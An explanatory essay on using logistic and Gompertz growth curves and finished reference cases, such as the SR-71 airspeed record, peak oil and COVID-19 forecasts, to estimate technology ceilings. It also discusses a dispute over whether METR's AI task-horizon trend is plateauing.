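# Using completed growth curves to forecast technology limits, and the reference-class problem

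## Growth curves, ceilings and reference cases

Growth in a technology usually slows eventually, and one way to estimate where it will stop is to compare it with growth that has already ended. Suitable reference cases include a population that rose and then levelled off, and the speed record for crewed jet aircraft, which has stood since 1976. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a more doubtful case because it is unclear where that growth will end. The comparison is part of trend extrapolation, in which forecasters fit a curve to past measurements and extend it into the future. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies, selected from 5,498 search results, that applied such methods to particular technologies. It found that growth curves and time series methods had remained popular over the previous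 decade.

If a quantity has grown tenfold in a decade, from 1 to 10, that rise alone doesn't show how close it is to its limit, because 10 is 91% of a limit of 11 but 1% of a limit of 1,000. A forecaster also needs to know whether growth has begun to slow, and how much slowing to expect at each distance from the limit.

The ceiling, written L, is the level that a growing quantity approaches and does not pass. Population biologists call it the carrying capacity, and people in other fields call it a saturation level or an asymptote. A quantity's position is its current level y as a share of the ceiling, y/L. Growth curves are equations that relate position to the speed of growth.

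### The equations

Exponential growth has no ceiling at all. Its equation and solution are

dy/dt = k y

y(t) = C e^(kt)

where C is the level at time zero and k is the proportional growth rate, meaning the amount added per unit of time divided by the level already reached. In exponential growth k never changes. A tenfold rise in ten years corresponds to k = ln 10 / 10, or about 0.23 a year, which compounds to 26% from one year to the next and doubles the quantity every three years. If the growth stays exponential, the next decade brings another factor of ten.

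An S-curve, or sigmoid, first accelerates, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the general case as exponential growth multiplied by a damping term H(y), so that dy/dt = k H(y) y. The damping term equals 1 when the level is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The simplest choice for it is a straight line, H(y) = 1 − y/L, and with that choice the S-curve is the logistic curve:

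dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L)

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

It has three parameters. L is the ceiling. The constant k is now the growth rate at the start, when y is so small that the bracket is almost 1 and the curve looks exponential. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when the quantity is at half its ceiling and growing fastest, by kL/4 per unit of time. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, write the same curve with K for the ceiling, α for the growth rate and a constant β that fixes the date of the midpoint.

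Vitanov and Ausloos also give a mechanism that produces the curve, in which a new technology spreads by word of mouth among K possible users, N of whom already have it. New adoptions depend on meetings between users and non-users, so dN/dt = b N (K − N), where b is a constant for how readily users persuade non-users. This is the logistic equation with k = bK. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to persuade others, and slow at the end because few people remain to be persuaded. If everybody hears of the technology from a broadcast instead, the equation becomes dN/dt = a (K − N), where a is the chance of adopting in each period. Adoption still approaches the ceiling K, but it is fastest at the start, so the curve is not S-shaped.

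### Position from the growth rate

Dividing the logistic equation by y leaves the proportional growth rate, g, on the left-hand side:

g = k (1 − y/L)

The growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises. Turned round, the equation gives the position:

y/L = 1 − g/k

Take a quantity whose growth began at 30% a year, now runs at 24%, and has reached a level of 10 in whatever units apply. Its position is 1 − 24/30, or 20%, and a level of 10 that is 20% of the ceiling implies a ceiling of 50. The same starting rate and the same level, with other current growth rates, lead to very different ceilings:

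| Growth rate now | Position | Ceiling if the level is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10% | 100 |
| 24% | 20% | 50 |
| 15% | 50% | 20 |
| 3% | 90% | 11 |

The k and g in the equation are instantaneous rates, but statistics usually give annual changes. If 30% and 24% are annual changes, the forecaster should first take the logarithms of 1.30 and 1.24, which puts the position at 18% and the ceiling at about 55. The starting rate matters more than this conversion. If growth had begun at 28%, the ceiling would be 70, and measurements from the early years of a trend are seldom precise enough to tell 28% from 30%.

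The formula also depends on the straight-line damping of the logistic curve. The best-known alternative is the Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825 as a law of mortality. According to Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, forecasters took it up from the 1920s for tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for automobiles. Its equations are

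y(t) = L exp(−exp(−k_G (t − t₀)))

g = k_G ln(L/y)

L and t₀ mean the same as before, but the inflection point comes at 1/e of the ceiling, about 37%, so more than half of the rise is still to come when growth starts to slow. The constant k_G is the proportional growth rate at the inflection point. Tjørve and Tjørve complain that many biologists misread it as the growth per unit of time divided by the ceiling, which is k_G/e at that point.

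For a forecaster, the curves differ mainly at the bottom. As y shrinks towards zero, ln(L/y) grows without bound, so a Gompertz curve has no fixed starting growth rate to compare with the present one. Its growth rate g falls by the same proportion every year from the beginning, and its position is y/L = exp(−g/k_G).

Suppose the fall in the growth rate from 30% to 24% in the example took ten years. On a Gompertz curve, k_G is then ln(30/24)/10, or 0.022 a year. This puts the current level at about 0.002% of the ceiling, and the ceiling near 470,000, compared with 50 on a logistic curve. The same two growth rates are compatible with ceilings that differ by a factor of almost 10,000, depending on which equation the forecaster prefers. A completed trend is appealing because it shows how growth slowed on the way to a ceiling in at least one real case.

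### Four kinds of ceiling

A curve can fit the data well without explaining the ceiling. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2023) generated artificial measurements of tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells, from a model in which a shortage of nutrients at the centre stops the growth. The logistic and Gompertz curves both matched the measurements closely, although neither includes a term for nutrients. Whether a ceiling will hold depends on its cause, and forecasters find out about different causes in different ways.

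Some ceilings follow from the definition of the quantity, so they are known before growth begins. The share of households with a telephone, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Sandberg and colleagues point out that such a ceiling removes one unknown from the fit. But growth may stop well below it. An epidemic cannot infect more than the whole population P, but if people mix at random and each infected person initially infects R₀ others, the population reaches herd immunity once P(1 − 1/R₀) people have caught the disease. With an R₀ of 3, that is two-thirds of the population.

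Other ceilings come from physics. No heat engine working between a source at 1,500 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn more than 80% of the heat into work. This limit follows from thermodynamics, so a forecaster can calculate it without data on how engines have improved. A finite stock is also a physical bound, but a forecaster has to estimate its size and can be badly wrong. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, for example, yet Sandberg and colleagues found in 2021 that forecasts of an imminent peak in world production had failed fairly consistently.

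A third kind of ceiling applies to a single design. Engineers can calculate and test the point at which a given engine will overheat or a given material will fail, and they may know it very precisely. A different engine or material may still go further.

Growth can also stop because nobody will pay for more. Oil extraction, for example, ends when the next barrel costs more than buyers will pay for it, even though there is still oil in the ground. Economic limits are the hardest to establish in advance because the evidence consists of budgets, prices and the projects that people chose not to start, all of which can change with a new customer or a new war.

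Several such limits usually apply to the same quantity, and growth stops at the lowest. A forecaster therefore has to determine which limit caused a plateau before using its value to forecast another case.

### The airspeed record

The speed record for aircraft is a good test of these distinctions because it rose for decades and then stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay about S-curves in arguments over AI, treats the record as three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and then gave way to a better one. The last, which the essay identifies as ramjets, stopped at about 3,500 km/h, and the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster was lacking. Derek Price, a physicist who studied the growth of science, described a similar succession for knowledge. In Vitanov and Ausloos's summary, growth saturates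 once new ideas run out and stays slow until a new trend starts another stage.

The record itself needs checking. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) ratifies aviation records, and its entry *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists a speed of 3,529.56 km/h on 28 July 1976 in a Lockheed SR-71 "Blackbird", an American reconnaissance aircraft. The essay therefore has the right speed but the wrong engine, because the FAI lists the flight under turbo-jets. (A turbojet compresses incoming air with a spinning compressor, whereas a ramjet relies on the aircraft's own speed to compress it.) Secondary sources can get the speed wrong too. The web table *Aircraft Speed Records* correctly gives 2,193.16 mph for the same flight but converts it to 3,326.60 km/h, about 200 km/h too low. A forecaster who copied the metric figure would show the record falling between 1965 and 1976, since FAI's *R.L. Stephens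 (USA)* puts the turbojet record of 1 May 1965 at 3,331.507 km/h.

The FAI's figures show the levelling-off clearly. The 1976 speed is 5.9% above that of 1965, a gain of about half a per cent a year, and both aircraft, the YF-12A and the SR-71, used the same model of engine, the Pratt & Whitney J-58. Even this overstates the growth in the 1970s, because the SR-71 had been in service since 1966. In the FAI interview *Eldon Joersz* (2016), the pilot recalls that nobody doubted the aircraft could break the record, and that the work lay in scheduling and coordinating the flights. A point on a chart of records gives the date of a measured attempt, and the capability may be years older.

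The record stopped at 3,530 km/h, although neither the definition of speed nor physics sets a limit there. Speed has no maximum by definition, unlike a share of a total, which cannot exceed 100%. *Aircraft Speed Records* shows that the rocket-powered X-15A-2 had already flown at 7,274 km/h in October 1967, more than twice the speed Joersz reached nine years later. The X-15A-2 does not count against his record because it was not a jet.

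The evidence for a design limit is direct. Joersz explained that the SR-71 was designed for a maximum of Mach 3.2 (3.2 times the speed of sound) but could reach Mach 3.3 if the temperature at the compressor did not exceed 427 °C. On the record flight, the aircraft reached that temperature at about Mach 3.29. The heat limit of one engine installation therefore explains the height of the plateau almost exactly.

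It does not explain why the plateau lasted so long, because earlier engines had also reached their limits and faster ones replaced them. Astral Codex Ten's economic explanation is plausible but has less support. Joersz remembered people asking why the Air Force was still flying such an expensive aircraft, and he mentioned that the fuel crisis of the 1970s counted against a flight round the world. These complaints were about the cost of flying an existing aircraft. They suggest that a faster successor would have struggled to get funding, but they don't show that anyone proposed one and was turned down.

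If the limit was economic, it should be broken once somebody is willing to pay, and there are now signs of this. The American company Hermeus is building a series of uncrewed prototypes to beat the SR-71. New Atlas' *Quarterhorse 2.1 takes flight on way to beating 50-year-old SR-71 record*, from March 2026, describes a jet engine with a precooler in its air inlet to prevent overheating, the problem that held Joersz to Mach 3.3. A later version is to combine a turbojet with a ramjet. The project is still far from the record, and the fastest flight in a later New Atlas report, *SR-71 successor?*, reached Mach 1.21. Another vehicle, the Talon-A, has already flown faster than the SR-71. Wall (2026), in *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone*, reports that it has made more than ten flights and is capable of five times the speed of sound. But the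 Talon-A has no pilot and launches from a carrier aircraft in flight, so it too falls outside the class of record that Joersz set.

A forecaster who concluded in 1976 that turbojets were close to their ceiling would have been right for the next fifty years, but the same conclusion about aircraft in general was already wrong by a factor of two.

### The inference from finished cases

A reference case is a past trend that a forecaster uses as a comparison for a current one. It is a finished case if its growth has ended, so that the ceiling is there to observe. The inference from a finished case to a current trend has the following form:

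1. The finished case has a known ceiling.
2. The current trend resembles the finished case in the relevant respect.
3. So the forecaster can read the current trend's position from the finished case.

Suppose the finished case had slowed to 80% of its starting growth rate when it reached a fifth of its eventual ceiling. If the current trend has also slowed to 80% of its starting rate, the forecaster infers that it too is at a fifth of its ceiling, and multiplies the present level by five to estimate that ceiling. The forecaster doesn't need the logistic equation, because the finished case shows how slowing relates to how close a trend is to its ceiling. This is an advantage when the choice of equation can change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

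People who reason this way often say they calibrate the current trend against the finished one, meaning that they use the finished trend to set the scale of the current one. Browning and Simpson use the word in a related sense when they calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until its output matches the measurements. Forecasters also use it in an unrelated sense, to describe probabilities. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Such a forecaster may still pick a poor finished case, and scaling one trend by another does not by itself yield a probability.

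The strength of the argument depends on what "the relevant respect" means. If it means that both trends slow in the same way as they approach their ceilings, the conclusion follows, but the second premise then contains nearly everything that was in doubt. The forecaster cannot check that premise from the current trend alone, because the later slowing has not happened yet. If the phrase means a looser similarity, such as both being technologies or both having grown at 30% a year, the premise is easy to accept, but the conclusion no longer follows from it.

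The premise about the ceiling is also less simple than it looks. The turbojet record has a known ceiling of about 3,530 km/h for a crewed aircraft with one type of engine, under a temperature limit, in a period when nobody had paid for a faster one. Each qualification narrows the range of current trends that the record resembles. Without them, the reference class is aircraft in general, and the X-15A-2 had already flown at twice the supposed ceiling before Joersz set his record. Joersz's flight belongs to both classes, and a forecaster who wants a ceiling for a new machine has to decide which class that machine belongs to.

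## Why early data rarely reveals the ceiling

Measurements of a trend seldom show where it will stop until growth has clearly slowed. Sandberg and colleagues explain why with the damping term H(y) in their growth equation. H(y) stays close to 1 while the level is low, so early measurements reflect almost nothing but the starting growth rate k. Since a trend far below its ceiling has produced hardly any data on its own damping, forecasters need finished cases such as turbojets, which have a complete record of it.

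Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. If two different ceilings would produce exactly the same measurements, the ceiling is unidentifiable, and more measurements don't help. A ceiling can also be weakly identifiable, which means that perfect data would determine it but small measurement errors change the estimate a lot.

### Identical data from different ceilings

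Sandberg and colleagues show the unidentifiable case with a simple damping function:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

H is the smaller of the two values in the bracket. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H equals 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line and reaches zero at L. Suppose a quantity has grown at a steady 30% a year and is now 10. On this curve, its history so far would be the same whether its ceiling were 20, 200 or two million. Even infinitely many perfect readings would show only that the ceiling is at least 20. Nor could anyone use them to predict the inflection point, because growth is fastest when the slowing begins.

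Real processes probably don't have such a sharp corner, but Sandberg and colleagues regard such functions as crude approximations to many of them. The standard account of how a technology spreads divides buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. All the early sales go to the first two groups. If the majority buy for different reasons, those sales contain no information about how many of the majority will follow. The same problem arises in a simulated epidemic with two groups, 10% and 90% of the population, that differ in immunity and incubation period. When Sandberg and colleagues ran it with two quite different sets of values, the case counts stayed the same for 18 days and then diverged strongly. A forecaster on day 18 would have had to make the same forecast for both.

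Even data up to the inflection point does not always reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also draw curves that are identical up to that point and then level off at different heights, because the damping increases faster in some than in others. A forecaster who has seen the first half of a curve can infer the second half only by assuming something about its shape, such as that it is symmetric like the logistic curve.

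### How exact the data would have to be

The situation is better in principle with a logistic curve, since three exact readings determine all three parameters. Suppose readings at equal intervals are 1, 1.98 and 3.883. The only logistic curve through them has a ceiling of about 100. But if the last reading is 3% too low, the ceiling drops to about 25. If it is 3% too high, at 4.0, no logistic curve fits, because the quantity grows by a factor of 1.98 in the first interval and 2.02 in the second, and proportional growth on a logistic curve never speeds up.

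The earlier example, in which a slowing from 30% to 24% a year implied a ceiling of 50, is just as sensitive to small errors. A true current rate of 27% would put the ceiling at 100, and one of 21% would put it at about 33. An error of three points is easy to make, because a year's growth is the ratio of two readings, and if each has an independent error of 2%, the ratio has an error of about 2.8%. Averaging over several years reduces the error but also obscures the change in growth rate that the forecaster wants to measure.

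For small errors, the effect on a logistic ceiling follows a simple rule:

proportional error in L ≈ error in g / (k × position)

If growth starts at 30%, an error of one percentage point in the current growth rate moves the estimated ceiling by about 7% when the trend is halfway to the ceiling, by 17% when it is 20% of the way there, and by two-thirds when it is 5% of the way. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis by Daly and colleagues that found a similar pattern in a sigmoid growth model. Early data constrained the growth rate well and the ceiling poorly, while data from after the inflection point did the reverse.

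The physicist Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker ran some 35,000 logistic fits on simulated data to find out how much data is enough to estimate the ceiling. They varied the errors in the points and the share of the curve that the points covered. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis (1994) gives a rule of thumb from the results. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) gives slightly different figures for the study, with 40,000 fits and 95% confidence for an error of 20%.

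The result is encouraging, but its conditions are hard to check in practice. A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar objection to a rule from an early COVID-19 paper that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. The paper's own ceilings were far too low, so it was also wrong to treat its forecasts as reliable. Errors below 10% are also hard to achieve in social and economic data. When Modis updated a curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, he found that the old values had changed by up to 80%.

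The rule of thumb also assumes that a logistic curve is the right one to fit. In a 1998 paper on technological forecasting, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and tested whether the quality of fit would show which type of curve had generated the data. In the passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Meade and Islam conclude that measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance. Choosing the wrong curve can cause a much larger error than the 20% in the simulations, because logistic and Gompertz curves fitted to the same trend can give ceilings that differ by orders of magnitude.

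### Why fitted ceilings come out low

Modis warns that fitted ceilings tend to be too low, so the errors don't cancel out over many forecasts. In his experience, every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the procedure's constraints allow, and noisier data strengthen this tendency.

Sandberg and colleagues found the same tendency when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates. Until the real inflection point arrived, each new fit placed it close to the date of the forecast. They also say that early estimates of the ceiling tend to settle near twice the current level. Doubling is a reasonable guess in the absence of other information, because the current level is the only indication of scale in the data. But since a logistic fit tends to put the inflection point near the present when the data contain little information about the ceiling, such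 a fit is weak evidence that growth is about to slow.

Modis corrects for the bias by making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that gives most weight to recent points. He says this requires judgement, but he offers no rule for deciding when the highest ceiling is too high. Even with this correction, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. Modis defended it by saying that 18% was within the expected error. That is a reasonable defence of a single miss, though the miss was in the direction of the bias.

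Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. This works if damping is weak at first and builds as the level rises. If damping sets in quickly once growth begins, the estimate is better treated as an upper bound. To choose between the two, the forecaster again needs to know something about the process that the early data don't show.

### Ceilings called too early

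The best-known case is oil. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert forecast that production in the United States would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. His method treats the total amount extracted so far as an S-curve, so yearly production follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the S-curve's inflection point. American production did peak in 1970, and shale drilling didn't raise it to a new high until almost fifty years later. World production continued to rise after 2000, while other forecasters kept announcing that the peak was near.

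Hubbert and his successors had better reasons than most people who predict a ceiling. The stock of oil was finite, costs were rising, production figures were plentiful, and many individual regions had already followed a bell-shaped curve. The weak point was probably the size of the stock. Total extraction is limited to the oil worth extracting, and that amount grows when prices rise or drilling improves. As the American forecast shows, this kind of ceiling can hold for a long time before a new technique raises it.

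Forecasts of COVID-19 went wrong much faster. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the actual number was at least ten times as high. These forecasts also had a precedent, because logistic curves had fitted the first Chinese outbreaks well. But those curves were fitted after the outbreaks had ended, and the forecasts for other countries left out second and third waves.

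Official bodies have made similar errors with solar power and birth rates, according to Astral Codex Ten. In edition after edition of its annual World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency forecast that the amount of solar power installed each year would level off, but it kept growing. The forecasters treated the latest year as the top of the curve. They had some excuse, because the agency's main scenarios start from policies that governments have adopted or announced, and solar power depended for years on subsidies that governments could withdraw. Such scenarios show what those policies would produce, so they make poor forecasts if governments keep adding new policies and solar panels keep getting cheaper.

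Birth rates have a floor because they cannot fall below zero, so the United Nations was right that a steady decline must eventually flatten. But its projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly had the decline flattening soon after they were made, and the rates kept falling. The essay suggests that South Korea's rate may have turned in the past year, while those of Colombia and Chile are still declining. When a rate is still far above zero, knowing that the floor exists doesn't help predict when the decline will flatten.

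Astral Codex Ten chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often forecasters call a ceiling too early. A fair count would also include correct forecasts of levelling-off, which attract less attention. In each case, the forecasters had a sound argument that growth would eventually reach a limit, but it didn't justify the date they predicted.

### A logistic curve for AI task lengths

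In a recent dispute about AI, we can follow one such forecast from the fitted curve to the first results. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

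Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the same measurements were consistent with a plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR had classed as state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest growth was already over.

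That date depends heavily on how the fit weights errors. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes, so a 10% error is nearly 14 minutes, while a 100% error for GPT-4 is only four minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts almost twelve times as much. The curve therefore has to follow the latest few systems closely but can be wrong by large factors about the first five years.

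There is a case for each choice. Someone who wants to know how many hours of work the next system can do may care about errors in hours. But the whole series bears on whether proportional growth has slowed, and a fit to raw horizons makes little use of most of it. At the inflection point of a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate has fallen to half its starting value, so if the fitted curve were right, the horizon should have been taking twice as long to double by June 2025 as it did at the start. Kwa and colleagues had found that the doubling time was holding steady or possibly getting shorter.

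METR also tried a logistic curve in its first paper, and according to Ge and colleagues it put the inflection point far in the future, well beyond the forecast. Ge and colleagues put it in the past, although they used the same family of curves and overlapping data. Such disagreement is typical of weak identifiability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new measurements, explains that with only the left side of a logistic curve to fit, small differences in the data can yield "wildly different asymptotes". Ge and colleagues' inflection point also came only five months before the last of their data, where a biased fit would tend to put it.

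Ge and colleagues reported a much smaller squared error for their curve than for METR's exponential, 27 against 340. The comparison favours their curve because they had fitted it to minimise squared error, while METR had not fitted its exponential that way. They acknowledge this, and say they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it because there were too few systems to hold any back.

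### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on a single curve. They proposed a reason for the slowing, in which a system's ability is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here h is the horizon, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. "Base" is the ability of the underlying language model, which improves with more data and larger models. "Reasoning" is the later technique of training a model to work through a problem in steps, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In the preferred version, base and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve.

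When quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add. If three technologies each contribute 10% a year, the total grows at about 30%. The rate falls to 20% when the first reaches its ceiling, to 10% when the second does, and to zero when the third does. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth is exponential before the first inflection point, slows as each curve saturates, and stops after the last. New technologies can hide the slowing as long as they keep arriving. On this view, METR's chart stayed straight because reasoning took over from base models just as they were levelling off.

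The fitted dates only partly support that story. The estimated inflection point for base models is 21 November 2024, which falls within the data. The one for reasoning is 6 June 2026, more than six months after the last system in the sample. The forecast of a plateau therefore depends on the estimated ceiling of a curve observed only before its inflection point. It also assumes that no third technology will appear. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

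They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the assumption that the two contributions multiply, and that the division into two leaves out data engineering, network architecture and anything that companies keep private. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and present their own model as an alternative worth considering. Astral Codex Ten, which puts their paper at the top of its list of misidentified S-curves, treats it as a plain forecast. That is a little unfair, although a curve with a ceiling is a prediction even if it wasn't meant as one.

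### The implied ceiling and the later measurements

Ge and colleagues don't give the height of that ceiling, but we can estimate it roughly, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) lists METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. The inflection point, 6 June, falls between those dates. Doubling the two horizons gives a ceiling of between three and four hours.

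METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. After a correction in March, METR put the model's horizon at around 12 hours, at least three times the implied ceiling. The seven-month doubling time also gave too low a forecast. Starting from Kwa and colleagues' later estimate of 110 minutes for o3, it would have led to about five hours by February, while a four-month doubling time would have led to about ten. The exponential curve had the right general shape, but forecasters still had to choose which years to take the growth rate from.

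Estimates of large horizons are uncertain. The 12-hour figure already includes the March correction, which fixed a mistake in the analysis and lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). METR also estimates that errors in the human task times may inflate the best systems' horizons, and that removing this effect might cut them by about 30%, with a possible range of 0 to 60%. The single logistic curve would still be too low after a 60% cut, which would reduce 12 hours to just under five.

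The two-component model is harder to judge, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and level off only afterwards. By then METR's tasks were too short to measure the best systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take a human eight hours or more, and the longest take about 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". If a system solves almost every task, the results can't show how much more it could do. If the chart had flattened at that level, the cause might have been the tasks rather than the systems.

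The meaning of METR's unit may also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. They do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart, but they point out that nobody can assume difficulty will keep rising with the logarithm of human time beyond the present range. If difficulty rose faster there, the horizon could level off while the systems kept improving at the same pace.

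In November 2026 METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week for systems such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If these figures are right, the horizon is now more than ten times the ceiling implied by the single curve, and the plateau in the two-component model is not yet visible. But both accounts are second-hand, and results from the new tasks are hard to compare directly with the old chart.

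The trend also looks different outside METR's tasks, which have answers that a computer can check. In the November tests, METR asked systems to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on real research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks an AI can handle is growing far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

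These figures don't support the ceiling of three to four hours, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to METR's measurements, and OpenAI's success rates were still rising steeply in October. But a 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks would have been only a few hours that month, when the reported horizon on METR's tasks was rising toward a week. A success rate also can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI's series must eventually flatten even if the systems keep improving.

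## Methods for comparing an unfinished trend with finished ones

When a trend's own data don't determine its ceiling, a forecaster has to draw on other information, which can be a single number from past cases, the shape of their curves, the relation between their size and speed, or the distribution of their ceilings. Using more information from past cases makes the forecast more definite, but also more dependent on whether those cases resemble the current one.

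### Fixing one parameter from outside

A forecaster can fix one of the logistic curve's three parameters at a value taken from a finished case or from theory, then fit only the other two. If that value is wrong for the current trend, the estimates of the other two shift to compensate, and the curve may still match the early data so closely that nobody notices the error.

Sandberg and colleagues used simulated data to test how much knowing the growth rate helps in estimating a curve's ceiling. They drew a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five readings before the inflection point, the last at 27% of the ceiling. They added random noise to each reading, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is more than the true value of any of the first three. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over the possible values before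 seeing the data) and updates it with each reading. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they fixed it at its true value.

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the process gives better estimates, and the average estimate did move closer to 1 when the growth rate was known. But their prior gave equal probability to every ceiling between 0 and 2, so a procedure that ignored the readings would have averaged exactly 1. The estimates also varied more when the growth rate was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.14. If those figures describe the spread between repetitions, the typical error of a single estimate was about 0.19 with the growth rate known and 0.18 without it, so a forecaster with only one trend and one set of readings would have gained nothing from knowing the growth rate.

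The growth rate is probably the wrong parameter to fix, because early data already determine it fairly well. Outside knowledge of the ceiling is much more useful, and if the ceiling follows from a definition, each reading directly shows how far along the curve the trend is.

A forecaster who doesn't know a trend's ceiling can assume several values and work out what growth each implies. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, did this for the world's solar capacity, which was 2.2 terawatts in 2024. In an International Energy Agency scenario for limiting warming to 1.5 °C, solar capacity reaches 5.5 terawatts by 2030 and 24.2 by 2050. Given solar's growth so far, Wagenvoort found that capacity would probably fall short of this path if its ceiling were below 25 terawatts and exceed it if the ceiling were higher. The calculation shows which ceilings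 are compatible with the scenario, but doesn't estimate the ceiling itself.

### Putting finished curves on one scale

Growth curves for canals and mobile phones differ in their units, dates and speeds, so they are hard to compare on one chart. In 1971 Fisher and Pry, who studied how new technologies replace old ones, introduced a transform that removes most of these differences. Write f for the position, y/L. On a logistic curve,

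f = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

f/(1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

The Fisher–Pry transform, ln(f/(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of the ceiling reached, turns a logistic S-curve into a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the inflection point. It converts 10% of the ceiling to −2.2, 50% to 0 and 90% to 2.2, so growth from 10% to 90% takes (ln 81)/k, or about 4.4/k.

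To compare cases, a forecaster divides each series by its ceiling, applies the logit transform, fits a straight line and compares the slopes. If one finished case took 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling and another took 40, their slopes are 0.22 and 0.11 a year. A current trend with a slope of 0.22 should then take about 20 years to cover the same range, if it is logistic.

Dividing by the ceiling is difficult for a current trend because its ceiling is unknown. Suppose its readings at equal intervals are 1, 2 and 4. With an assumed ceiling of 1,000, the transformed values rise in steps of 0.694 and 0.695, and with a ceiling of 100, in steps of 0.70 and 0.71. Both sets of values plot as nearly straight lines with almost the same slope. When f is small, the transform is nearly equal to ln y − ln L, so changing the assumed ceiling moves the whole line up or down and barely changes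 its slope. A forecaster can therefore use the slope of an early trend to compare its growth rate with those of past cases, but not to estimate how close it is to its ceiling.

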